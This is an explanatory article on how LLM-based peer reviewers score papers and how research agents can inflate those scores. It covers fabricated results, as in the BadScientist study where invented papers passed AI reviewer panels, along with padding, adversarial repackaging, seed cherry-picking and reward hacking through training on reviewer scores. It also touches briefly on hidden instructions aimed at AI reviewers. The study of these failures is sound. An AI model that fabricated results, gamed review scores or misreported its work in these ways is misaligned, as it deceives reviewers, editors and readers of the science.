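# Gaming of LLM-based peer review scores by automatically generated research content

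## How research agents and language-model reviewers work

Gaming of AI peer review means raising a paper's review score by more than its scientific merit has risen, whether or not anyone intended it. This has become a practical problem because AI systems now both write and review papers. A research agent is an AI system that carries out some or all of the steps from an idea to a finished paper. A language-model reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools such as web search, that reads a paper and returns a written review and a score. If the score rises with something a research agent can supply without doing better science, generated papers will score higher than they deserve.

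Research agents and language-model reviewers copy the roles in human peer review. Researchers submit a manuscript to a journal or conference, a few experts list its strengths and faults and often grade it, and an editor or committee uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. In machine learning, where most work on automated research has taken place, the leading outlets are large annual conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Developers of language-model reviewers mostly fit and test their systems on ICLR papers because ICLR publishes reviews and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers.

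### From an idea to a finished paper

One of the best-documented research agents is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university partners. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe its four phases in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. In the first phase, a language model builds an archive of research ideas in a field the user names, writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work.

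In the version that starts without human-written code, the system next writes an experiment script, runs it and stores the result as a node in a tree. It marks a script as buggy if the script crashes or if a second model, which can read images, judges the plots unclear or misleading. A language model picks the most promising of the working nodes based on their performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots, and the system branches from there with a modified script. This selects for good numbers and good-looking plots before any reviewer sees a paper. The search runs through four stages: a prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to measure its contribution.

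The system then fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, adds citations across 20 rounds of literature search, and revises the draft several times. Finally, its own language-model reviewer, the Automated Reviewer, grades the paper. A full run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. People had picked the three from the system's larger output but had not edited them. Human reviewers scored one of them 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard, and it lists wrong implementations of the central idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common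 failures.

Sakana AI's current system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), dates from October 2026 and uses coding agents working in parallel for each step. One agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, and a different agent runs the experiment against them. The developers say that loose checking in the earlier versions could lead to weak validation and overfitting, and several additions address this. When the system drafts its own task, it checks that the program scoring candidates during the search uses separate data from the program scoring the winner afterwards. An audit agent compares the manuscript's numbers and conclusions with the stored results and flags overclaiming. The earlier AI reviewer still gives the finished papers what the developers call proxy scores. The developers used a development version to co-produce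 a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted after limited human edits.

Research agents can produce papers cheaply and quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, puts the cost of an early AI Scientist paper at about $15. It also reports that another system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running.

### From a finished paper to a score

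The Automated Reviewer is a typical language-model reviewer. It gives a language model the paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, which serve as the rubric. The model returns lists of strengths and weaknesses, sub-scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a preliminary decision. The system generates five such reviews, then calls the model again, in the role of a senior committee member, to weigh them and merge them into one verdict.

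Reviewer systems score a paper several times because scores vary between runs. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews, writes that even the most consistent model gave identical scores across ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. Averaging reduces this variation but doesn't correct a preference that all the runs share.

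Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer against real ICLR decisions and compared it with a NeurIPS experiment from 2021, in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On 2025 papers, which the model could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer reached 66%, the same as the human committees. The errors behind the two figures run in opposite directions:

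| | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% | (83 + 48) / 2 ≈ 66% |
| Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 52% | 17% | (48 + 83) / 2 ≈ 66% |

The comparison is rough because the two pools of papers differ, but a paper that ICLR had rejected had about an even chance of passing the Automated Reviewer. These were ordinary papers written by people who had not tried to raise its scores.

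The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public tool, reaches its number by another road. Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe the steps. The tool converts the PDF to text, writes search queries about the paper's topic, finds and summarises related work on a public preprint server, and writes a review with those summaries at hand. For the score, the model first grades seven qualities: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity of writing, value to the community, and placement in prior work. A linear regression fitted on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions then combines the seven grades *d* into one score:

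score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*₇*d*₇

The weights *b* are the values that best reproduced the human scores. A weighted sum lets one quality make up for another. If the weight on clarity is positive, clearer prose raises the total even if the experiments remain weak.

On 147 further submissions, the rank correlation between the Stanford tool's score and one human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The tool scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 75% of the time. A single human reviewer's score did so 84% of the time, but that score had fed into the decision. The tool's written criticisms did less well in an outside evaluation by developers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), who compared public review tools on PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers. They report that 59.8% of the Stanford tool's criticisms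 passed the benchmark's test, a measure called precision, compared with 95.5% for their own tool.

Turning a score into a yes or no requires an acceptance threshold, usually the cut-off that best separates papers with known decisions. The threshold has to come from the same reviewer's scores, because models and people use the scale differently. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), three models reviewed 50 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave 4.3 on average and GPT-5 gave 6.8. GPT-5 gave the rejected papers an average of 6.41, well above the 5.18 that humans gave the accepted ones, so a human threshold applied to GPT-5's scores would let most of the rejected papers through. GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as people did (a correlation of 0.62), but its average scores for accepted and rejected papers were only 0.87 points apart,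 against 1.53 for humans. The two open-weight models, from the Llama and Qwen families, barely separated the groups. Fitting a threshold to a model's own scores corrects for its generosity, but the threshold is still based on human-written papers, and the same score may not mean the same thing for a generated paper.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other reviewer designs, including models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of expert reviews, teams of agents that each assess different aspects of a paper, and reviewers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward.

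### What the scores are for

People put review scores to three uses: advice to a venue, comparison of research agents, and feedback inside an agent's own loop.

When a venue uses a score only as advice, human reviewers also assess the paper and a committee makes the decision. A gamed score can still displace a better paper or waste a reviewer's time, but people have a chance to catch it.

Comparisons of research agents lack that buffer because the score is itself the finding. Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to show that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models and when it gets more computing power. If newer models also write more persuasively, that would raise scores too, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the research improved or the writing became more persuasive. Jiang and Ng recommend agentic reviewing as an automated metric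 for research agents, which could speed up work on automated discovery.

When a research agent has a reviewer in its own loop, it uses the review score to guide what it writes. Kong and colleagues cite ARIS, a system that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision. Part of that gain may be real, because ARIS also ran more than 20 experiments and cut unsupported claims, but a score from within the loop cannot show how much. CycleResearcher, which Wu and colleagues describe, also uses the score to train the model that writes the manuscripts, with rewards from a reviewer model trained to imitate human scores. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the writing model can learn to exploit the reviewer's consistent errors without anyone intending it.

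### How far venues have automated reviewing

Venues have so far used language-model reviews only as advice, while handling very large numbers of submissions. NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions to its main track and 20,518 reviewers in 2025. AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and then ran the largest trial of AI reviewing to date.

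Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report on that trial in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. The system examined each paper in five passes, for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The organisers had the system give no score or recommendation, so authors had no AI score to inflate.

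In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most of all for finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor points, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Some respondents worried that authors would optimise papers for AI reviewers. Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-error test, which inserts a known flaw into a paper and checks whether the review finds it. Their system caught 64% of 783 flaws, compared with 43% for a single plain request to the same kind of model. Because the system gave no scores, the test could not measure whether finding a flaw would have lowered a paper's score.

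The other large conferences have moved more cautiously. For ICLR 2025, a language model commented on the human reviews but not on the papers. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that 18,946 reviews received comments and that 26.6% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews. ICML 2026, with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, randomly assigned some of its reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is weak evidence about how the models themselves affect scores, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to a use it forbade.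 NeurIPS also has an AI-assisted reviewing experiment for 2026, which is cited in *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI-assisted review.

Fichtl and colleagues also read the reviewer policies of 111 venues in May 2026. Of the 63 AI conferences, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. AAAI was the only one that ran an AI reviewer itself. Of the 48 medical journals, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI.

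### Good reviews and scores that resist manipulation

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewing appeared in October 2026, in King and Worthington's (2026) *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The study used 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews before an author submits to a journal. Former editors of major journals called these reviews among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews in 134 blind pairs. It ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, overall and in each of seven areas such as methods and weaknesses. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it ranked the AI review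 higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

An AI judge might favour AI reviews for their prose style, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a machine. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts that favoured the human reviewers and one on 40 cardiology manuscripts that mostly favoured the AI. Their own study used a newer model and a stronger human benchmark than most, and it is good evidence that a current model can write a more useful review than a well-paid expert.

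The study of the Harvard service compared the text of the reviews, and the service tells its reviewers to help the author and not to dwell on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so the study is not evidence about scores. A model can criticize a paper perceptively and still score it generously. GPT-5 did something like this in the test by Fichtl and colleagues. It raised 46% of the concerns that they classed as essential in the human reviews, more than either of the other models, but scored the papers 2.5 points above the human average.

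University faculty wrote the manuscripts for human readers, and nobody had revised them against Claude or selected them because Claude rated them highly. A reviewer can be accurate on papers like these and still be easy to manipulate, because resistance to manipulation depends on how the score changes when someone alters a paper without improving the science. Testing this takes at least two versions of the same paper. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the AI review it produces. In Turner's account of the plan, authors would revise against the public prompt, and the editor would also read a second AI review from a private prompt. Authors would have no chance to optimise for that second review.

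Neither review would examine the paper's artifacts (its code, logs, data and configuration files). Claude received only the text, figures and tables, which makes this manuscript-only review. A careful reader can tell from a manuscript whether a table supports the sentence beneath it, but cannot tell from a plausible table whether anyone ran the experiment.

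## What counts as gaming a review score

An inequality makes the definition of gaming precise. Let S be a paper's average review score and M its scientific merit on the same scale. A change from version p to version p′ that raises the score is gaming if

S(p′) − S(p) > M(p′) − M(p)

If a revision raises a paper's review score from 5 to 7 but the better science justifies only one point, the other point counts as gaming. The same test can be applied to a research agent by comparing its typical papers before and after further training.

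Merit has to be defined independently of the score, because otherwise the two could never differ and gaming would be impossible. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes the same problem for people who adapt to an automated decision. Its example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their open-source contributions. If contributing makes people more skilled, an applicant who contributes more has improved. If skilled people just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the applicant's rating but not their skill. The company has to know how skilled the same applicant would be with and without the extra contributions, and it cannot learn this from ratings alone. The same problem arises with papers, since careful researchers tend to write thorough appendices, but adding an appendix does not make research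 careful.

Experimenters rarely measure a paper's full merit, and instead make edits whose effect on merit they can control. A content-fixed test changes only the presentation, so the score should barely move, while a planted-error test makes the paper worse, so the score should fall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge has to pass both, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every content-fixed test. They had seven model judges assess whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of edits that left the right answer unchanged, but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that should have changed it. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer, because a model that did this would be testing itself. They couldn't judge by the size of an edit, since a two-word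 change can turn a sound claim into an overclaim and a rewritten paragraph can leave the claim as it was.

Human reviewers are another outside measure of merit, but a noisy one. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) studied 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform for computational linguistics conferences, and found a correlation of only 0.264 between human scores for the same paper. One human review is therefore weak evidence of whether a revision deserves an extra half-point, though averages over many papers can be more informative.

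### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The general principle behind gaming is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the economy. The more familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hatzel and colleagues apply it to peer review, where scores that reflect quality today may stop doing so once authors optimise their papers for them.

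*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, which it takes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four have counterparts in reviewing:

- Regressional: scores track merit imperfectly, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- Extremal: optimisation produces papers unlike the ones on which scores and merit went together.
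- Causal: a feature accompanies merit without producing it. The rejected papers in *Review Arcade* were much shorter on average than the accepted ones, but extra pages would not have made them better research.
- Adversarial: an author who knows the measure sets out to exploit it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of this idea precise for reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for the true objective, is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

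J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

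Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For reviewing, the policies are ways of producing papers, and a reviewer that reliably scores even one kind of worse paper above a better one is hackable. This is probably true of every reviewer, human or machine. But hackability only means that some change would raise the score while making the papers worse. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments are needed to find out how easily research agents discover such changes.

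### Padding and the wider use of "reward hacking"

Suppose a research agent adds three pages of general discussion to a paper, which raises its score from 5 to 6 while its merit stays at 5. This padding games the score by a full point, but it does not meet the condition for a hackable proxy, which requires the true value to fall. Skalse and colleagues note that a proxy and a true value can be an unhackable pair even if one sometimes rises while the other stays level. Padding meets their condition only when it makes the paper worse, for instance by burying a weak result where readers will miss it.

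Everyday use of "reward hacking" is looser and covers any way of scoring well on a measured objective that fails the purpose behind the measure, which clearly includes padding. "Reward gaming" and "reward hacking" are interchangeable. NeurIPS published the paper by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but its abstract still defines "reward hacking". In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking strictly, as rising reward with falling true preference, but they also include length bias among its standard forms. In one of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened a model's answers from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answers' overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 22.8 to 24.1, so the padding did not make them worse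 by that measure.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the notion of an unhackable proxy too restrictive and define reward hacking relative to a baseline of ordinary behaviour, such as human driving. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the baseline. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars that optimise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving but strands the cars on the ramps.

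GPT-5's review scores would count as a proxy in this sense, because they correlated with human scores on ordinary submissions. A research agent trained on those scores would be reward hacking only if its papers became worse. Gaming requires only that the score rise more than merit does. If training raises merit by half a point and the score by three points, two and a half points are gaming, even though the science has improved.

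### Three questions that separate the routes

Papers with equally inflated scores can have very different faults, and finding them takes different checks. Three questions separate the main routes:

| Question | If the answer is no | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reported work take place? | Fabrication | Logs, data and cited sources |
| Does the reported number measure what the paper says? | Experimental shortcut | Code, data and evaluation settings |
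| Did the edit add evidence? | Padding or repackaging | The versions before and after the edit |

Reporting a table of results from a training run that never happened is fabrication, and the research agent in the BadScientist study writes whole papers from fabricated results. An experimental shortcut produces a real result that is not evidence of the ability the paper describes, as when a model scores 95% because the test answers leaked into its training data. Padding adds text but no new evidence. Repackaging rewrites existing text without changing the methods, data or results, and Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) automate it in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* with a method they call adversarial repackaging.

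The routes can overlap, because a rewrite that begins as repackaging becomes fabrication once it describes an experiment nobody ran. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also separates changes in presentation from convincing prose about fabricated content, which it treats as the more severe failure. Hiding instructions in a manuscript to direct an AI reviewer is a security breach, unlike the routes here, which work through what the paper openly presents as its science.

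### Selection and training as processes

Selecting papers by score, or training a research agent on scores, can produce papers that take any of these routes. For example, an agent might write fifty papers and its operator might submit the highest-scoring one. That paper may be the best of the fifty, or it may have the most flattering invented table, the least visible data leak or the most padding, and the operator may not know which.

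Luck alone inflates the winner's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this regressional effect. If the score X̂ is merit X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution, a paper with score x̂ has an expected merit of

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If merit averages 5, scoring errors average zero, and errors vary as much as merit does, a paper that scores 8 has an expected merit of 6.5. The other 1.5 points are expected error, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them.

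If a score's error is independent and normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected merit. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models, which give a language model's answers a numerical score, to imitate a larger "gold" one that stood in for human judgement. When they optimised answers against a small model, either by picking the best of many or by reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell, which independent, normally distributed error cannot explain.

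*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the sum of a true goal and a discrepancy. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large true values (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. When papers are heavily optimised for a reviewer's score, a few very large scoring errors may therefore matter more than many small ones.

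### Hard cases

Clearer prose is hard to classify as gaming because clarity is partly a merit. *APRES* (2026), which describes a revision system that can keep experimental results fixed, suggests that the papers with most to gain are those rejected because their writing hid their contribution. Suppose a confusing paper scores 4 although its evidence would justify a 6. A rewrite that raises the score to 6 makes good work usable, which a sensible measure of merit would include, but if the score rises to 8, the extra two points are gaming. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer may credit clearer writing, but that better presentation should not systematically inflate a paper's apparent scientific value. Sub-scores can help separate the two effects, because a rewrite should improve the grade for clarity, but a higher grade for the soundness of unchanged experiments needs an explanation.

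Hatzel and colleagues let a language model make only superficial edits to papers over ten rounds. Scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. When unedited papers were reviewed repeatedly, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so noise accounted for much of the movement. The team could not tell how much of the remaining gain was gaming, and recommended that human reviewers assess the original and edited versions of many papers.

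A hallucinated number is fabrication even if nobody intended it, because no experiment produced it. It is also gaming if the paper scores higher with it than with the true number or an acknowledged gap. Reviewers may do little to discourage such errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports a test on 60 papers in which the researchers changed five numbers in the text to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet scores fell only slightly.

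Intent matters when a venue decides whether to punish an author, but a score can be inflated without it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base language models with versions that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations raised the rate of fabricated ones by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. An evaluator that counted citations without checking them would have favoured the post-trained models' answers. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite, and does not claim that they meant to deceive. Miller and colleagues point out that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, and cite work arguing that people can have legitimate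 reasons to influence an automated decision about them.

Rerunning an experiment until a seed gives a good result is an experimental shortcut. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, so one method gives slightly different results with different seeds. Suppose a method averages 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will average about 81.5%. The best result comes from a real run, but it does not measure the method's usual accuracy. Reporting it is not misleading if the paper says it is the best of ten and also gives the average. A research agent can take this shortcut without any plan to mislead, because keeping the experiments with the best results also keeps lucky seeds.

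An honest pilot study can also receive an inflated score. Suppose an author tests an idea on twenty examples, says so plainly, and earns a higher score for candour. The author deserves credit for keeping the claims in line with the evidence, but the sample is still small, so a score suited to a full study would be inflated even though the author did nothing wrong. Candour can also be tactical, as when the system built by Yang and colleagues planted limitations that steered criticism away from a paper's original weaknesses.

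Reviewers may more often err by penalising candour. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which language-model reviewers penalised statements that disclosed risks and rewarded confident overclaiming. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports simulations in which language-model reviewers scored some human-written papers on limitation-oriented topics less favourably. With such a reviewer, deleting a truthful caveat could raise the score while making the paper less accurate, which would meet even Skalse and colleagues' strict condition.

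Adding a real experiment improves a paper, and a score increase that matches the value of the new evidence is not gaming. But research agents usually add experiments and rewrite the text together, as ARIS did. Miller and colleagues classify a change by whether it raises true quality on average, so they would call a mixed revision an improvement no matter how much the author oversold it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) instead allows both manipulation and real improvement in the same model. An experimenter could estimate how much each contributes to the score by having reviewers score an intermediate version that adds the new experiment in plain words and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. The difference between that version's score and the final score would show how much the rewriting contributed.

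## Papers whose experiments were never run

Fabrication is the plainest form of gaming, because any credit a reviewer gives for experiments nobody ran is unearned. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much credit language-model reviewers give such papers. They built a research agent that runs no experiments and writes papers around invented results, then had a panel of three OpenAI models review the papers. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and the computational linguistics conference ACL published it in July 2026. According to its project page, *BadScientist* (2025), it won a best paper award at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as main authors.

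### How the study wrote and scored its papers

GPT-5 proposed 25 research topics modelled on ICLR submissions. For each topic the research agent devised a method, made up data for it, ran code only to plot the made-up data, and assembled a complete paper with figures, tables and references. It presented each paper in one of five ways, or in all five at once:

- Exaggerated gains: the paper claims a very large improvement over the best existing method.
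- Selective comparison: the paper compares its method with rivals that make it look good, and the main table omits any measure of variation.
- Statistical display: the paper adds precise p-values, error bars and tidy tables of settings.
- Polish: terminology, cross-references and layout are flawless.
- Flawed proof: the paper contains a theorem whose proof hides a mistake.

Because all the papers report invented results, comparing the strategies shows which way of presenting such results gets the highest review scores. It does not show how an honest paper with the same features would score.

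The agent wrote four papers per topic under each of the six set-ups, 600 in all. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), an automated check by the coding agent Claude Code, found this design in the submitted code and judged the pipeline complete enough to run. The audit could not recompute the acceptance rates because the submission linked to its raw results instead of including them and lacked the analysis scripts.

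The reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Each model scored every paper from 1 to 10 on the same rubric, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the three scores. The models reviewed only the manuscript, without searching the literature or running code. GPT-5 read the reviews and recorded whether each one raised a concern about the paper's integrity. The study did not cover hidden instructions to the reviewer, forged credentials or collusion.

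The team set two acceptance thresholds by running the panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions whose mix of human scores and decisions matched the whole pool. At a threshold of 7, the panel accepts about the same share of real papers as ICLR did (31.73%). The other threshold, 6.667, is the lowest score for which ICLR had accepted at least half of the papers scoring at or above it.

If each model gives a whole-number score, the average of three scores moves in steps of a third, and the next possible value below 7 is 6.667. A one-point change by a single reviewer can therefore move a paper from one threshold to the other. The calibration is also uncertain. By the study's own error formula, a sample of 200 papers gives the panel's acceptance rate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so at the threshold of 7, the true acceptance rate for real papers could be anywhere from about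 21% to 42%.

### How often the panel accepted invented results

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparison | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Statistical display | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Flawed proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
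| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Papers with exaggerated gains passed the threshold of 7 about twice as often as real submissions, a gap too large for the calibration error to explain. Even the least successful strategy, selective comparison, got invented papers accepted about as often as real ones. The better-known figure of 82.0% is harder to interpret because it uses a lower threshold, at which the panel would also accept more real papers.

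With about 100 papers per strategy, sampling error alone could move the 67.0% by about 9 points either way, and probably more because four papers share each topic. The lead of exaggerated gains over selective comparison is far larger than that, but its lead over statistical display is borderline.

The panel raised somewhat more concerns about papers that exaggerated their improvements than about papers using any other single strategy, but it also accepted more of them. An expert might instead treat an extraordinary improvement as a reason to look harder. Combining all five strategies worked less well than exaggeration alone and drew the most concerns. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reviewers have more to notice when a paper uses several strategies.

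Published versions of the abstract disagree about the highest acceptance rate. The project page and the results table give 82.0%, but Jiang and colleagues' abstract on ACL's website gives 18%, which is probably a copying error. No acceptance rate in the table is 18%, but the panel rejected 18% (100 − 82) of the exaggerated-gains papers at the lower threshold. An 18% acceptance rate would also be well below ICLR's rate for real papers, so it would hardly support the abstract's conclusion that AI reviewers are systematically vulnerable. The rest of the abstract is the same in both places, and the NeurIPS listing of *BadScientist* has a blank where the number should be.

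*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, a November 2026 paper on how research agents and reviewers adapt to each other, still cites the 82% figure and adds that it comes from AI reviewers. No conference accepted these papers.

### Voicing a concern and accepting anyway

Jiang and colleagues call it a concern-acceptance conflict when a reviewer raises an integrity concern about a paper but still gives it an accepting score. Depending on the strategy, o3 raised integrity concerns for 26% to 51% of papers, while the other two models did so for at most about 8% under any strategy.

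Depending on the strategy, o3 still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it raised concerns about, or about a third when weighted by how often it raised concerns under each strategy. The share ranged from 50% to 100% for o4-mini and from 0% to 75% for GPT-4.1, but the more extreme figures rest on very few papers. Under statistical display, for example, o4-mini raised concerns about 2.4% of the papers, so its 100% describes about two of them. The o3 figures are more reliable because they rest on more than twenty papers per strategy.

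o3's concerns may have affected its scores even though the conflict rate was a third. Measuring the effect would require comparing those scores with the ones o3 gave to papers it had no doubts about. The concerns may also have varied in seriousness, and GPT-5 sorted them without human checks. A reviewer who asks for missing code can reasonably still recommend acceptance, but one who suspects that the results are invented cannot, because the paper has nothing to contribute without them. A weighted sum of separate qualities, such as the Stanford tool's score, does not capture this dependence on the results.

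Reviews of papers by the research agent FARS show that integrity concerns can accompany lower scores. *FARS* (2026) reports on 282 human reviews of 140 of its papers and an integrity audit that used the papers' artifacts. The audit flagged problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, 0, but in only 2.0% (one review) of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. The contrast with BadScientist has several possible causes, including that these papers came from real experiments, that the reviewers were people, and that an audit of logs and code can find a specific discrepancy, which is harder to excuse than a suspicion formed from the manuscript.

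### What averaging more reviewers can fix

Jiang and colleagues also prove a result about panels. Suppose *M* reviewers score a paper on a scale from *a* to *b*, each with independent random error of variance σ². Let μ be the score the panel would give if these random errors cancelled out completely, and let γ be the distance between μ and the acceptance threshold. The probability that the panel's decision differs from the one that μ implies is at most

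exp( −*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ) )

This is a concentration bound, a limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Because *M* is in the exponent, the bound shrinks quickly as the panel grows. On a scale from 1 to 10, with σ = 1 and a paper one point from the threshold, the bound is exp(−*M*/8). That is about 0.69 for three reviewers, which is a weak guarantee, and 0.02 for thirty. Real error rates can be much lower than the bound, as they were in the team's simulation of 5,000 papers. Going from one reviewer to three in that simulation cut the variance of the random error to about a third.

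The bound limits the panel's distance from μ, which is the panel's own settled opinion and may be far from the paper's merit. To see the difference, write the score that reviewer *m* gives as

*s*ₘ = *q* + *B* + *e*ₘ

where *q* is the paper's merit, *B* is an error that all the reviewers share and *e*ₘ is the reviewer's own random error. Averaging removes the random part and leaves *q* + *B*, which is μ.

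Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 2, but its convincing tables lead every reviewer to overrate it by 5.5 points, so that μ is 7.5. If the random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the acceptance threshold is 7, a single reviewer wrongly accepts the paper 69% of the time. A panel of three wrongly accepts it 81% of the time, and a panel of ten does so 94% of the time because its average score varies less.

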